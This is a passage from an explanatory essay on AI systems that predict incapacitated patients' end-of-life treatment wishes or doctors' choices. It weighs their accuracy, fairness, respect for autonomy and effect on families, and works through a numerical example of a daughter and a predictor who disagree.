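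All three models predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' own partners did. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, similar to or slightly better than what surrogates usually achieve. The comparison with partners is the stronger evidence because the partners and the models were predicting the same people's answers. Always predicting the more common answer might come close to 70.6%, depending on how many participants wanted resuscitation. The test also covered only one decision, and people can want resuscitation but not months on a ventilator.

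### Predicting from the patient's own words

The 2024 proposal is a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model on text by or about one patient, such as her medical records, emails, blog posts and answers to questionnaires. They could repeat the medical material more often in training to give it more influence. Doctors could then ask the model what she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how far she would want her family involved. In S's case, the model might find signs in her writing that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

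The case for P4 relies on language models' success at predicting other preferences, such as film ratings. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues also cite an experiment that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. They say the simulations predicted answers to a social survey with about 85% accuracy, and argue that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

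But the 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulations got right. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the simulations would have been right 68% of the time (0.85 × 80%), no better than surrogates.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a less encouraging experiment, in which language models simulating real people predicted fewer than 60% of those people's individual choices. Neither experiment concerned medical treatment, so P4 needs its own test. Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a prototype when they published their paper in 2026. One of them owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

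### Predicting what doctors would do

A system from the Dutch city of Delft also deals with life support, but it predicts doctors' choices instead of the patient's. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026), Thoral, de Metz and colleagues asked 36 intensive care specialists and trainees at two Amsterdam hospitals whether they would continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it in each of 25 hypothetical cases. The researchers then estimated how much weight the doctors gave each of 12 factors.

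A doctor who enters a patient's details sees what percentage of colleagues would probably make each choice. In one example, only 9% would continue. The doctor enters the patient's values, one of the 12 factors, by selecting whether future physical disabilities are "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable". The system therefore can't help a doctor who doesn't know what the patient would accept.

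It can show how much the patient's values matter to doctors compared with other things. The model works with the logarithm of the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it. Learning that disability would probably be unacceptable to the patient lowers this number by 3.28. Each 15-year step in age lowers it by 1.85, so the difference between a patient of 55 and one of 85 lowers it by

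2 × 1.85 = 3.70.

In this model, a 30-year difference in age counts for slightly more than the patient's own view of disability. The doctors also had separate information on frailty, life expectancy and likely organ damage, so age was not simply a proxy for those. The exact figures are less certain, because Thoral and colleagues assumed that every 15-year step in age has the same effect, and their own checks suggested it doesn't.

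Making these weights visible lets a hospital ask whether its doctors should give age so much importance. But a doctor could mistake the percentage for evidence about what the patient wants. Thoral and colleagues note that in similar experiments, the general public was more likely to choose withdrawal than doctors and nurses were. They also acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion, and they tried to limit this by showing percentages instead of advice. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for Councyl, the company that developed the technology.

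### Testing predictions in hospital

Nobody appears to have tested any of these systems in real decisions for patients who can't speak. The news feature *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project that plans to test models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The project was still "in the conceptual phase". Its leader, Ahmad, hopes to predict patients' preferences correctly about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates do.

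Ahmad can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. This could make a model that favours treatment look better than it is, because patients who recover well may be glad that doctors treated them, while those who died or never regained capacity can't object. Earp and colleagues add that a serious illness can change people so much that they may answer differently afterwards than they would have before. They suggest asking people who are likely to lose capacity soon what they would want, and comparing their answers with predictions based only on earlier data.

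### Group data and the individual

Some philosophers object that even accurate statistics about other people are the wrong basis for deciding what happens to this patient. S may have reasons that most women her age don't share.

A predictor can also be much less accurate for some groups than its overall score suggests. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a majority in which 70% would refuse resuscitation, and 100 belong to a religious minority in which 80% would want it. A model that has no information about religion and predicts refusal for everyone will be right for 630 people in the majority and 20 in the minority, so its accuracy is 65% overall but only 20% for the minority. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* argues that even equal error rates would not make a predictor fair, because it should also represent each patient's worldview faithfully.

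P4 is meant to answer this objection by using the patient's own words. But Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warn that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the most common views in its original training data while imitating the patient's way of writing, which would make a group prediction sound personal. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly the personal data affects the model, and that only tests can show how well this works. A useful test would be to train the model on people whose wishes are known to be unusual and see whether it predicts those wishes or the typical ones.

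Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, accept a very strong version of the objection for the sake of argument. They say that predictors could still make decisions about a patient's best interests more accurate, more consistent and faster. Such decisions are common in intensive care.

A more modest use of AI is to predict what similar people would choose and treat that as evidence of what would be good for the patient. This avoids the main difficulty because nobody has to claim that the group's choice is the patient's own. If a woman arrives with no relatives and no records, and 80% of similar people would refuse a treatment, her doctors have some reason to doubt that it would be good for her. They should still look for anything that sets her apart from the group.

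### A prediction is not a choice

Starke and Jox argue that a correct prediction would not be enough to respect a patient's autonomy. A guess can be right by luck, and in their view respect requires another person who understands the patient's reasons. They also say that a model can't take moral responsibility for the decision, an objection clinicians make to AI in general.

Earp and colleagues reply that relatives don't always have to understand a patient's reasons either. If a grandfather has said he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can follow his wish without knowing why he holds it. A language model could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke.

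The reply about the grandfather is convincing, but it relies on a wish he had stated. A prediction is weaker evidence, because the patient may never have considered the question. Like the grandfather's statement, the email would help because the family can read it and judge whether the patient meant it. They can't check a general summary of his personality as easily.

People also disagree about what a model should predict. If someone had refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, Earp and colleagues would want the model to recommend the treatment that fits his deeper values, rather than simply predict what he would say. That is reasonable for a needle phobia but harder to apply to a woman who fears dying on a ventilator, because deciding whether her fear is a psychological obstacle or one of her values is itself a value judgement. Their approach also makes accuracy harder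 to measure, because existing tests count a prediction as correct when it matches what people say they would choose.

Showing a prediction to the patient while she can still correct it can turn it into her own choice. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that P4 could draft an advance directive for her to edit and approve. In related work, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in four workshops to train a prototype AI to represent them in planning future care. A patient who approves a draft has made the decision herself, so doctors no longer have to rely on the model's accuracy. Without time and advice, though, she might approve the draft as carelessly as some clinicians approve AI recommendations.

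### Old words and present wishes

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. At that rate, even someone who knew exactly what a patient used to want would be right about her present wishes only about 70% of the time. A predictor based on old data could not do much better unless it could also predict the change.

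The source of a patient's past statements also matters. People often write on social media to make an impression, so a joke there about preferring death to a nursing home is poor evidence of what someone would choose. Earp and colleagues point out that people may also want to impress their family or doctor when they discuss future care. They would let patients decide in advance which material the model may use. A patient might reasonably allow it to use her medical questionnaires but not her private emails.

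Earp and colleagues say that surrogates and written directives can also miss changes in a patient's wishes. A model might even have more recent information than a daughter who hasn't seen her mother for months. But a patient who lacks capacity may still show signs of what she wants now, such as by repeatedly pulling out a feeding tube or relaxing when a visitor arrives. These signs don't prove that she would refuse or accept treatment, but a person at the bedside can notice signs that a model trained on old text would miss.

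The timing of the decision also matters. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing models for leaving out the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses severe brain injury as its example. A patient might accept a ventilator for a week while doctors learn how badly she is hurt, but refuse it for a year. A model that gives one answer about "life support" would not capture that difference.

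### Families

Deciding for a relative can be very distressing, and a prediction might relieve some of the burden. But some families might feel excluded. Earp and colleagues discuss the worry that a relative who disagrees with the model would have to prove her case. They answer that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to see the prediction.

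They also see a possible benefit when a model's prediction differs from what relatives say the patient would want, because the difference could prompt relatives to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. A son might want treatment to continue because he isn't ready to lose his father. But a different prediction is poor evidence of a selfish motive, since the model may be wrong. Doctors who treated the difference as an accusation would add to the family's distress.

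Patients may give less priority to involving their family once they learn that surrogates often don't know what patients want. In research cited by the 2024 proposal, only 21.8% still gave it priority after learning this. This finding weakens the assumption that nearly everyone would prefer a relative's guess to a more accurate one, but it doesn't show that the other patients would want a machine to decide. Some patients would also want doctors to consider their family's interests.

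### When the daughter and the predictor disagree

Suppose the woman with severe lung disease loses consciousness before the doctor can ask about nursing care. Her daughter thinks she would want the breathing tube, while a predictor estimates that she would refuse it. Assume that the predictor is right 70.6% of the time, like the best Swiss model, and that daughters are right 68% of the time. Assume also that they make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate whichever option the patient prefers. In 1,000 such families, the results would be:

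| | Daughter right | Daughter wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor right | 480 | 226 |
| Predictor wrong | 200 | 94 |

The predictor and the family disagree in 426 cases, and the predictor is right in 226 of them (53%). When they agree, they are right in 480 of 574 cases (84%). This predictor would therefore be most useful for reassuring families who already agree with it, and would do little to settle a disagreement.

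If the doctor uses the prediction as evidence, she tells the daughter that the chance of refusal is about even and asks her why she thinks her mother would want the tube. The daughter might remember a conversation from when an aunt moved into a nursing home. If daughters with such a memory are right 90% of the time, the chance that the mother would refuse falls to about 21%, and the doctor has good reason to use the tube.

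Without such a memory, the decision depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that letting the woman die when she would have wanted treatment is twice as bad as putting her on a ventilator against her wishes. By the same reasoning used for the treatment threshold, the doctor should withhold the tube only if the chance that the woman would refuse it is above two thirds. At 53%, the doctor could use the tube for a trial period and agree a date to reconsider, because doctors can remove a tube later but can't reverse a death.

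If the prediction is the default, doctors withhold the tube unless the daughter gives them a good enough reason not to. That is hard to justify when the predictor is right in only 53% of disagreements. Doctors could overrule a daughter who knows her mother well but can't recall a particular conversation, and follow a model that is hardly more reliable than she is. A predictor with 85% accuracy would be right in about 73% of disagreements, which would make a default easier to defend. A default also makes more sense for patients who have no surrogate, although an independent person would need to review the prediction because these patients have nobody to challenge a mistake.

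If the prediction alone determines the decision, doctors withhold the tube regardless of what the daughter remembers. The 2024 proposal cites Hubbard and Greenblum, who argued in 2020 that predictors should replace families if the predictors are more accurate and less biased. But higher average accuracy is a poor reason to ignore what the daughter knows, because a predictor can be more accurate on average and still be less reliable in a case where a relative knows something important.

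Starke and Jox doubt that these three uses would stay separate. They argue that once people know a predictor is more accurate than families, surrogates will not feel free to disregard it, and its predictions will in practice determine the decision. The evidence on automation bias makes this a serious concern. Earp and colleagues suggest starting with small, controlled studies that measure how much pressure families feel to defer. Doctors could also record the daughter's view and her reasons before showing her the prediction, so that she doesn't start from it.

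While she can still decide for herself, a patient could choose how a prediction of her wishes will be used. One woman might want her daughter to decide, using the prediction as evidence. Another might want doctors to follow the prediction so that her daughter doesn't have to bear responsibility for the decision. Doctors should respect the second choice too, provided she understood how often the predictor is wrong.
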